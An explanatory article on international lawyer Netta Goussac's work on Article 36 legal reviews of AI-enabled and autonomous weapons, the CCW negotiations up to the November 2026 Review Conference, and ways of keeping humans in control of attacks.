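# Netta Goussac on legal reviews of weapons and autonomous weapon systems

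## Goussac's career and the law behind her work

Netta Goussac is an international lawyer who specialises in the law on which weapons a state may have and how its forces may use them. She has advised the Australian Government and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. She now combines legal practice with research for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies armaments and conflict. Since about 2018 she has written mostly about autonomous weapons and military uses of artificial intelligence.

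Her readers are mainly officials, such as the lawyers who must clear new weapons and the procurement staff who buy them. States have argued since 2014 over whether autonomous weapons need a separate treaty, and in November 2026 they postponed the decision until at least 2028. Meanwhile, armed forces are buying and using such weapons under existing law, and Goussac writes about what that law requires of them in practice.

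### Career and publications

Goussac graduated in arts and law from the University of Western Australia in 2006 and took a master's degree in international law at the Australian National University in 2009. She spent seven years in the Australian Government's Office of International Law, advising the government on matters including the use of force, disarmament and counter-terrorism. She next became the ICRC's regional legal adviser in the Pacific, a post she held from 2014 to 2017 according to an older ICRC biography, and helped national authorities ratify and implement treaties on the law of war. She then joined the Arms Unit of the ICRC's Legal Division, where she worked on new technologies of warfare and legal reviews of weapons.

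She probably moved to SIPRI in 2020. AMLD, a machine-learning conference in Lausanne, still listed her under her ICRC title that year, and SIPRI published a report of hers in November. Her title on SIPRI's pages appears as both Senior Researcher and Associate Senior Researcher. The second is the one to use now, because it appears on her current ICRC contributor page, which also lists her as Special Counsel at Lexbridge, an international law practice. SIPRI's *Staff directory* lists associate senior researchers separately from the institute's own research staff.

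Goussac's move from the ICRC to SIPRI affects whose views her work represents. The ICRC has a role under the Geneva Conventions and has to be able to talk to every side in a war. Its legal positions are the institution's own, whoever drafted them. It settled its official position on autonomous weapons in May 2021, when Goussac was already writing for SIPRI, so it would be wrong to quote that position as hers. A SIPRI report carries its authors' names and represents only their views. Some of her work falls between these two categories. She wrote her 2019 post on legal reviews while at the ICRC, but under her own name on a blog that publishes individual analysis, and SIPRI and the ICRC issued the June 2020 report jointly.

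Nearly all her longer work also has co-authors, chiefly Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun, Marta Bo and Alexander Blanchard. The main items, four of which appear on SIPRI's own list of publications, are these:

| Date | Title | Authors | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Safety net or tangled web* (blog post) | Goussac | ICRC |
| June 2020 | *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* | Boulanin, Davison, Goussac, Peldán Carlsson | SIPRI and ICRC |
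| November 2020 | *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Boulanin, Goussac, Bruun, Richards | SIPRI |
| June 2021 | *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* | Boulanin, Bruun, Goussac | SIPRI |
| March 2023 | *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* | Bruun, Bo, Goussac | SIPRI |
| September 2025 | *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* | Blanchard, Goussac | SIPRI |
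| February 2026 | *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* | Goussac, Boulanin | SIPRI |

### The law on attacks and on new weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, limits how armed conflicts may be fought. It applies to all sides, whoever started the war. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

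Three of those rules matter most here. Distinction means that forces may aim only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military target, if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to check the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the facts turn out to be different. The ICRC regards all three as customary law, which binds states that never joined the Protocol.

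Applying these rules requires judgement about a particular place and time, so no one can settle proportionality for a weapon in general when it is made. The same bomb may be lawful against an ammunition depot in a desert and unlawful against an identical depot beside a school.

A state can settle some legal questions early, though. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this an Article 36 legal review. The reviewer checks the weapon against the Protocol and every other international rule that binds the state, including treaty bans on particular weapons and the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or can't be directed at a military target. The review covers the use the state expects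 to make of the weapon, not every conceivable misuse. Article 36 sets no procedure and doesn't require a state to publish or share its findings.

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol, including Russia and China but not the United States, Israel or India. The United States has nonetheless reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own defence policy. The ICRC argues that all states have to carry out reviews in some form, since a state that does not know what its weapons do cannot meet its other obligations. Whether customary law requires reviews remains in dispute.

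An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Specialists call these two steps the weapon's critical functions. Some ship-mounted guns that fire automatically on incoming missiles are AWS, and navies have had them for decades. A machine that steers itself but waits for a person to choose the target is not an AWS. The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons probably will not know whom or what they will strike, or when and where.

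That uncertainty creates the legal difficulty. Suppose a commander sends a munition to circle over an area for six hours and dive on any military radar it detects. The commander checks the area at launch and finds no civilians near the known radars. In the fourth hour, the enemy parks a mobile radar next to a clinic. The radar is still a military target, but someone now needs to weigh the harm to the clinic, and the commander may not know that. Unless the commander limited the area and time tightly enough for the first assessment to hold, somebody has to be able to stop the weapon.

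An AI decision-support system, by contrast, analyses data or recommends actions, including possible targets, to a person who decides. In the radar example, it would report a probable radar at certain coordinates, and an officer would choose whether, when and with what to attack. A person therefore still applies the three rules at the time of the attack. But an officer who approves a long list of suggestions at a few seconds each decides in form only, and people tend to trust a machine's output more than they should, which is known as automation bias. Article 36 also less clearly covers such software, which is not itself a weapon but may form part of a means or method of warfare.

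### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. It has 128 parties and five protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a new protocol have a precedent in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

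The talks began informally in 2014. In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, as recorded in the UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and any party may take part. It works by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. At the next Review Conference, in 2021, the ICRC and several campaign groups pressed for work on a treaty, but states agreed only to keep talking, as Al Arabiya reported in *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Amnesty International UK attributed the failure mainly to Russian and US opposition.

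In 2023 the parties narrowed the group's mandate to formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty, a declaration or something else. The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a draft, the "rolling text", from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By then the subject had also reached the UN in New York, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

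The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, it describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets, possibly with lethal effect, without an operator intervening. It excludes cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. That formally places decision support outside the talks. The group listed several ways to comply with IHL: a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, a means of switching the weapon off where feasible, and steps against biased data and automation bias. It also affirmed that no one can transfer responsibility to a machine. The ICRC objected that the group had restated general principles without agreeing on any prohibitions. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends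 with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text fell short of the progress made during the talks but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

These drafts reflect a long disagreement about how much new law the weapons need. The United States holds that existing law is enough. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. Russia and Israel also oppose binding rules.

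The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others. In the ICRC's version, states would ban weapons whose behaviour the user cannot predict and weapons that target people, and would restrict the rest. A ship's missile defence could stay in service within set limits. Supporters of the approach differ on which weapons to ban. If the ban covers only weapons that no one could use lawfully anyway, the treaty would mostly restate IHL. Banning every autonomous weapon that targets people would create new law, because some attacks with these weapons might be lawful under existing rules. Blanchard and Goussac's 2025 report is part of this debate about what international rules should contain.

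Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that began work in 2013, originally demanded a complete ban, and some thirty states had endorsed one by 2020. Most of that support has since moved towards the two-tier approach. Some governments fit none of these camps well. Japan, for example, told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones.

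### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what should follow the expert group's report. They had competing proposals in front of them, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the decision they reached:

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
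| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) put the figure at about 100. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

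None of this could overcome the consensus rule. The most detailed account of the last night is in Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account relies on what people said in the hallways. By Friday afternoon the draft referred to negotiating a "framework protocol". Over the following hours this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by half past three.

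On Saturday morning, the parties adopted a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group is to spell out how IHL applies to these weapons and what would help states to implement it, and to consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

The final document names no objectors. Conference president Julien Thöni said only that some countries had resisted the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold is the source for Russia's part in removing it. There is stronger evidence that the United States also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. A Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*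 (2026) lists it among the opponents, and the United States asked for a non-binding text in its own working paper.

ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate because the group must now write the instrument, not just its elements. Thöni expects the work to sort weapons into those that IHL forbids and those that states can regulate, which is close to the two-tier approach. But the parties struck the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate, and a delegation that opposes Thöni's reading can cite the deletion.

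The group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. If it recommends a protocol in 2028, the parties will still have to adopt it by consensus, and the protocol will bind only the states that join. A defence ministry considering an autonomous weapon in 2027 will therefore have to judge it by existing law.

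## How to review the legality of an AI-enabled weapon

The ministry makes that judgement through an Article 36 legal review. In *Safety net or tangled web*, her April 2019 post for the ICRC, Goussac breaks the task into four questions: what to review, which criteria to apply, what to do about uncertainty, and what process to follow. She has since developed her answers with Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland.

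### What to review

The reviewer has to decide whether the item is a "weapon, means or method of warfare" and whether it is "new". Neither answer is obvious for software, though both usually are for a shell or a rifle.

A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks. Russell Buchan, a law professor at Reading, defines means and methods of warfare in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). A means is equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability without being a weapon itself, and a method is the general way in which a force uses weapons or means. Buchan applies these definitions to three systems that Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Buchan classifies all three as means of warfare because they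 inform the choice of targets, even though officers make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate is not a means of warfare. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods more generally, so a targeting tool that counts as separate from the weapon could escape review there.

Goussac had already argued in 2019 that decision-support software needs a review if it forms part of a weapon system or of the way forces use one, because nobody can assess a weapon apart from its expected use. In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, she and Liivoja go further, warning that a narrow, legalistic reading of "new" or of "weapon, means or method" may make reviews less useful. They favour the "functional approach" of the Australian colonel Damian Copeland,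 in which the reviewer lists what the system does, asks whether international law regulates any of those functions, and checks that the force can comply. An AI-enabled surveillance vessel that harms nobody fits the Article 36 categories badly, for example, but the law of the sea may still regulate some of its functions. The approach gives a small legal office more work, and a government could fairly reply that Article 36 doesn't require it. Goussac and Liivoja present it as good practice, whatever a state's legal basis for conducting reviews.

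A missile that other countries have used for decades still counts as "new" for the state that buys it. Goussac also counts a modification as new if it alters the functions of a weapon that has already passed review. Belgium follows the same rule, as one of its officers explained at an ICRC round table, and applies it even to an added accessory.

Every software update raises the question of whether a weapon needs a new legal review. Buchan would require one only after a "material change", such as altering defensive cyber software so that it pursues an enemy into the enemy's own networks, but not after making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. Under this test, states need not review AI continuously. By contrast, Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through to in-service use, and the United Kingdom has said that any change in a system's use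 or capability leads to further review.

Buchan's test takes less work, but it works only if somebody notices that a change is material. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) notes that US guidance requires agencies to monitor AI after they buy it but sets no threshold for retraining, so a project team may treat a material change to a model as an ordinary software update.

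Weapons that learn after activation are even harder to review, because they change without anyone deciding to change them. Goussac concludes that deploying them would in effect invalidate the earlier review. Copeland, in *A Functional Approach* (2024), divides the review into three stages: advising designers, deciding before use whether the weapon is legal, and monitoring its legality during use. Monitoring would at least reveal that the weapon had changed, though perhaps only after it had carried out an attack.

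### Which rules to apply

Checking a weapon against a specific treaty ban can be quick. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are harder to use in a review, because the reviewer has no particular attack to apply them to.

Goussac thinks the reviewer should ask whether the weapon's design and intended method of use leave the operator or commander able to make the judgements that IHL requires. If they do not, the reviewer may have to refuse approval or require measures that restrict the weapon's autonomy. She considers a weapon beyond human control unlawful by its nature. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, likewise hold that a review of AI used in targeting must cover targeting law as well as weapons law. Buchan leaves more to the commander. He would have the reviewer ask whether the system makes compliance harder and, if so, attach conditions to the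 approval. For Where's Daddy?, which by design leads to strikes on homes, he would require the commander to estimate civilian harm carefully before every attack and to consider delaying it or using a smaller munition.

Goussac and Buchan also disagree about the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people when no treaty rule covers their case. Goussac tells reviewers to consider those principles when existing rules don't cover a weapon. Buchan treats the clause only as an aid to interpreting other rules. If the clause were a separate test, a reviewer could reject a weapon that selects human targets by itself even if the weapon met every other rule.

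A review may have to consider law other than IHL. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026), Goussac and Liivoja point out that human rights law may govern a system that military forces use outside armed conflict, and that the law on the use of force is relevant if a system informs a decision to act in self-defence. They want the reviewer to state the conditions under which use would be lawful, rather than give a single yes or no.

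Dustin Lewis, writing in the same ICRC series as Goussac's 2019 post, lists 16 elements that a reviewer might assess. Several concern what happens after an attack, such as whether investigators could attribute it to a person and a state, and whether they could reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs well enough for a court. Others concern the model, including its biases, its dependencies on other components, and its use of proxies for legally relevant facts. One of the most useful is a check for "normative inversion". IHL presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and software that treats everyone as a possible target until something clears them reverses that presumption. Lewis does not say that international law already requires any of these checks. They fit best in Goussac's framework as things to check once the reviewer knows which rules apply.

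### What to do about uncertainty

A reviewer has to foresee what a weapon will do in its normal or expected use. Goussac writes that AI makes this difficult because of how the system is designed and how it interacts with its surroundings. A reviewer who cannot predict the results with reasonable certainty cannot determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon. She asks how predictable and reliable a weapon must be at minimum, and finds no clear answer in IHL.

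Good test results are not enough to show that an AI-enabled weapon will comply with the law, because many modern models are opaque, meaning that even their developers cannot fully explain a given output. A recogniser might distinguish soldiers from civilians in every trial because of an incidental feature of the test images, and Buchan remarks that such compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Enemies can also exploit this weakness, for example by altering a school bus so that the software misclassifies it as a military transport.

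The usual remedy is to approve the weapon with limits. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to the conditions in which it is accurate. Where tests leave more doubt, the reviewer might allow only defensive use or require direct human control throughout.

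Conditions help only if the reviewer knows what the weapon's performance depends on. In Buchan's example, the tests showed that speed, terrain and weather mattered. An opaque model's performance may depend on something nobody thought to vary in the tests, which the checklist will then omit. If conditions cannot bring the risk under control, the only option left is to refuse approval, as Buchan accepts.

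### How to carry out the review

Goussac's 2019 post presents the ICRC's view that Article 36 implies a mandatory standing procedure, in which lawyers and technical specialists should examine the weapon's description and actual performance as early as possible. Buchan thinks a temporary committee or even a single official can satisfy the law if the reviewer has the expertise. He adds that early checks can be light but should become more intensive as a project moves from study to development. A state that buys a finished weapon cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another government's review.

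Lawyers reviewing an AI-enabled weapon depend on testing, evaluation, validation and verification, the technical work that shows whether a system performs as specified and suits its intended use. Goussac argues that traditional trials are inadequate for AI in the critical functions, partly because no one can simulate a changing battlefield in advance. Training and test data may also contain biases or assumptions about where the weapon will operate. She expects reviewers will need new testing standards.

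Goussac and Liivoja's 2025 post adds two practical difficulties. Developers revise AI repeatedly, so buying it is more like buying a service than a product, and a single review before delivery no longer fits the purchasing schedule. Companies also hold much of the performance data, so a state must secure access to it, by contract if necessary. Goussac and Liivoja insist that a finding that the expected use is unlawful should override all advice in favour of the weapon. Even if the review finds the use lawful, officials may still reject the weapon on technical, ethical or other grounds.

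### An invented example

Suppose a state buys a circling (loitering) munition like the one in the earlier radar example, with a learned recogniser for one type of truck-mounted radar. In desert trials, the recogniser mistakes 2 in every 1,000 civilian lorries for the radar. The reviewer approves the munition for flights of up to 30 minutes over open desert, within a fixed boundary, provided the crew has checked the area and can call off the attack. Three changes follow.

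The supplier issues a navigation patch that saves battery power. It does not change the choice of targets, the flight limit or the boundary, so it needs no new review, only a record that a competent person checked this. A different navigation patch might let the munition continue after losing its satellite signal, when the old version would have aborted. If the munition could then drift over the boundary, the patch would undermine a condition of the approval and should go back to the reviewer, even if a navigation change seems minor.

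Next, the supplier retrains the recogniser, which halves errors on lorries to 1 in 1,000. The supplier says the function has not changed, because the munition still looks for the same radar. But the retrained model now mistakes ambulances with roof aerials for radars, and the average error rate does not show this because ambulances are rare. The retraining calls for a new review, centred on the recogniser, because the old trials tested a model that is no longer in the weapon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also supports a new review when updates or retraining change a reviewed system's behaviour. Buchan's test should lead to the same conclusion, but only after somebody has run the new trials.

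Finally, the army wants to use the original munition, with its hardware and software unchanged, around a port town. If 5 civilian lorries pass under its sensor in the desert, the chance of at least one false detection is about 1%. If 2,000 pass under it near the port, the chance is about 98%, assuming the error rate stays the same and the errors are independent. A general plan to use the munition in towns needs a new review because the first review covered a different expected use. A commander who proposes one strike near the port needs legal advice on that operation, and the advice should begin with the fact that the approval does not extend there.

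If the recogniser also kept learning in flight, the approval would no longer be valid by the end of the first mission. The simplest solution would be to lock the model before launch and review each new version.

### Who reviews, and who has to

In 2019 Goussac counted fewer than 20 states with known formal review mechanisms, although more than 100 had developed or acquired weapons the year before. Izumi Nakamitsu estimated the number at around 20 at an event in April 2024, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2024), but cautioned that it is hard to establish. This appears to be the latest official figure. Buchan's 2026 article still gives "fewer than 20", but its source dates from 2019. Liivoja, in *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* (2024), reports that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures and that France has issued instructions for reviewers.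 Even if all 20 or so states belonged to the Protocol, they would make up little more than a tenth of its parties.

Australia has convened three expert meetings at which governments describe how they review autonomous weapons.

| Meeting | Main content | Goussac's part |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, March 2023 | 30 elements of possible good practice | First-named author of the report |
| Sydney, April 2024 | National practice, industry's role, information-sharing | Co-author of the report |
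| Geneva, March 2025 | National presentations, with a focus on autonomy and AI | Unconfirmed |

The 2023 meeting started from written submissions to the CCW talks. Sanders and Cavdarski, in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), found little development in those submissions over ten years. In Sydney the discussion was more practical. Participants asked what kind of modification requires another review. Several wanted users and their lawyers to know the conditions for which a reviewer had approved a system, to help them tell whether they needed a new review or only legal advice on the operation.

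Experts from eight states attended the 2024 meeting: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, including Goussac (2024), describe a community of "like-minded States" and concede that the practice of reviewing weapons remains "far from universal". Six of the eight states had already disclosed their procedures to Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) for the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, so the meetings have mostly deepened exchange among governments that were already fairly open. The Geneva meeting continued this exchange, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), which lists SIPRI among the institutions involved.

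States outside the Protocol must review their weapons only if another source of law requires it. Buchan cites the Protocol's wide membership and an 1868 declaration that already contained a duty to review in favour of a customary duty. But few parties to the Protocol seem to comply, and the United States and Israel are the only states outside it known to review their weapons. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects custom, and Israel recommends reviews without calling them obligatory. On this evidence, the argument for a customary duty is weak.

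Buchan, like Goussac and Liivoja, finds a stronger legal basis for review in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. A state that fields an AI system without checking whether its forces can use it lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan stresses that this duty is narrower than Article 36 because it requires a check before fielding rather than from the first study, and only against IHL. Goussac and Liivoja stress that it is also wider, because it covers more than weapons, means and methods and continues once a system is in service. Under the two arguments together, the United States would have to check a targeting tool before use and after significant updates, but not during early research.

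### Whether reviews are enough

Goussac wrote in 2019 that reviews "cannot replace the need for internationally agreed limits" on autonomy in the critical functions. She worked for the ICRC at the time, and it also sought such limits. But she and Liivoja called reviews "essential but insufficient" in a 2026 post, so the view was also her own.

Liivoja, who took part in the Geneva talks, recalls that at first the states keenest on legal reviews opposed any binding measures, which made supporters of new rules suspicious of reviews. Relying on reviews does have practical advantages. A ministry can review a weapon now, without waiting for consensus in Geneva, and can examine the actual system in more detail than any treaty could cover. The Dutch ambassador told a UNODA event in October 2024 that reviews also improve reliability, because manufacturers build to the limits that reviewers set.

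Critics reply that reviews are rare, secret and self-judged. The low count supports the first complaint, though secrecy may hide some reviews. States usually classify the results, which Buchan says makes outsiders doubt that the reviews are rigorous or happen at all. Each state also judges legality for itself. By one account from the Protocol's drafting, which Lewis cites, its conclusion does not bind other states. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, has suggested publishing some results or procedures, involving independent bodies in enforcement, and reopening a review automatically when new evidence of harm appears. Goussac and Liivoja ask only that states explain how, when and against which standards they review weapons. They accept that findings may stay secret. Such explanations might show whether a state has a serious procedure, but not whether it reached the right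 answer about a particular weapon.

More openness and more reviewers would not answer the objection Goussac and Liivoja stress most. Reviewers apply existing law and cannot supply a standard that states have never agreed on. Suppose two careful governments test the munition from the example and both find 2 errors per 1,000 lorries. One approves it for the desert and the other refuses. IHL sets no error rate, so neither has plainly broken a rule, and a better procedure would not settle their disagreement. At the October 2024 event, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC similarly called for common understandings of how the law applies to new technologies as a condition of meaningful reviews.

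Liivoja nonetheless thinks states don't have to choose between reviews and new rules. If states agreed to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, someone would still have to decide whether a given weapon was unpredictable, and in most countries the same reviewers would do that.

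## How to limit autonomy and keep humans in control of attacks

A reviewer who approves an autonomous weapon with conditions has to know which conditions would keep its attacks lawful. Goussac addresses this question in three reports, each with different co-authors. The 2020 report recommends practical measures. The 2021 and 2023 reports mostly describe how states and experts interpret the law, and they leave more questions unresolved.

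### What autonomy makes difficult

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that an AWS is triggered by its surroundings, so its user does not choose the exact target, time or place of a strike.

This causes several legal difficulties. The weapon relies on measurements, such as heat, speed or how closely an image matches a stored profile, while the law requires value judgements. There is no formula for how many injured civilians a destroyed radar is worth. How the law applies also depends on changing circumstances. A house can stop being a military target when the soldiers leave it, and software written months earlier may not detect that. Users also cannot limit effects they cannot foresee. Even a weapon with fixed rules is hard to predict, because the same rule has different results in different places.

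Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users must exercise judgement and intent in each attack and have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it. "Reasonable certainty" has no numerical threshold.

### Three kinds of control

Controls on a weapon's parameters of use restrict its types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the size of its effects. They include fail-safes, such as a function that aborts the mission if the weapon leaves its area. These controls work best when the targets are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, because their status will not change during the weapon's flight. They cannot compensate for a change in a target's status. A bridge, for example, is a lawful target only while attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A target profile that fits an army's trucks may also fit civilian trucks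 of the same model.

Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio, and an army can put up barriers and signs. These measures can compensate for a broad target profile if they reliably remove every civilian object that fits it. They are hard to apply in towns, and they do not protect an enemy soldier who surrenders inside the zone. Landmines are a discouraging precedent, because civilians kept dying even though armies fenced and marked minefields. In 1997, states agreed on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

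Under control through human–machine interaction, a person supervises the weapon and can veto a strike or switch the weapon off. A supervisor can react to events nobody foresaw at launch, whereas a preset limit covers such events only by chance. But people supervise machines badly. They stop checking a system that usually works, and they override one they distrust. Boulanin and colleagues cite the US warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example of such distrust. A supervisor whose attention has drifted also struggles to take over in an emergency. After US Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly forces twice in 2003, the batteries' commander asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

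Supervision takes a lot of people, too. The 2020 report cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to operate robots safely:

N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

One vehicle with one payload needs three people. By the same formula, a swarm of 20 would need 41 people. A force that buys swarms to save personnel is unlikely to provide that many. The ICRC (2026) lists swarm technology among the developments that risk eroding the limits IHL already sets.

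Supervision can also fail because the weapon is too fast or because the enemy jams the link. *Operationalising human control*, an article for military readers in Grounded Curiosity, suggests that forces may have to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. That would not work for a ship's missile defence, which is needed because people react too slowly. In such cases Boulanin and colleagues would tighten the controls on the weapon and its surroundings instead.

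Requiring a person to approve every target does not remove the problem. If the approval is a rubber stamp, they write, the system may be an AWS "masquerading" as a remote-controlled weapon. Early human decisions, including careful design by engineers, also cannot replace the users' judgment about the particular attack.

SIPRI and the ICRC tested these ideas at a workshop in June 2019, using fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of measures suited every case, but most cases needed all three kinds of control. According to the report, weapons that target people are likely to need closer human involvement in all circumstances, since a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment. That may mean a human choosing each target, in which case the weapon is no longer autonomous. The report allows for a few narrow situations in which weapons that target objects might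 not need supervision.

### How much human involvement the law requires

A government lawyer could object that all this assumes a duty IHL does not contain. On this reading, IHL regulates effects, so it forbids attacks on civilians and excessive harm but leaves armed forces free to use any mix of people and machines that avoids them.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) offer a method for identifying the points of disagreement. They start with three conditions for lawful use: people must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, administer its operation within the law, and trace what happened back to those responsible. They then ask who must do what to meet these conditions, when, and in relation to which places.

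The circling munition from the earlier radar example shows how this works:

- **Who:** Does the duty to check the target fall on the commander who ordered the launch, the analyst who mapped the radars, the operator on shift, or all of them?
- **What:** May software estimate how many people are near the radar? May it also decide that the expected harm is not excessive?
- **When:** If the munition strikes in its fourth hour, can the commander still rely on an assessment made at launch?
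- **Where:** How far may it travel from the area that the commander examined?

The answers depend on one another. Six hours over empty sea may call for less supervision than ten minutes over a town.

Boulanin and colleagues find that IHL gives no general answer about what type and degree of human–machine interaction is required. They ask states to say whether they think IHL governs only effects or also requires people to make certain judgements. They also ask states to explain their ethical reasons, because whether humans must be involved regardless of how good the weapon is depends on those reasons. States' answers could also apply to decision-support software, so Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the CCW talks might need to look beyond AWS.

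The objection is partly right. Additional Protocol I places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which implies that humans must decide something, but not that they must watch the weapon until it strikes. Still, the effects reading removes fewer limits than it seems to, because users must foresee and restrict what the weapon does. At the 2019 workshop, supporters of both readings accepted all three kinds of control as a minimum. They would disagree about a weapon so reliable that supervision no longer reduced unlawful harm. Under the effects reading, a force could let it operate unsupervised, while the other reading would still require a person to judge the attack.

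### What IHL permits, prohibits and requires

In November 2022 SIPRI brought 27 legal experts to Stockholm to discuss such questions, with funding from the British foreign ministry. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) combines the experts' views with states' submissions to the CCW talks.

IHL permits commanders to rely on autonomous functions for part of their work, such as gathering and checking information about a target. The experts agreed that this reliance has limits, but for different reasons. Some cited the rules addressed to humans or the need for someone to be accountable. Others argued that engineers cannot translate terms like "excessive" into technical indicators, or cited the Martens Clause. For example, to support the presumption of civilian status, programmers could make a weapon hold fire when its confidence is low. Most of the experts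 welcomed this as an extra safeguard, but not as a replacement for a person's own assessment of doubt.

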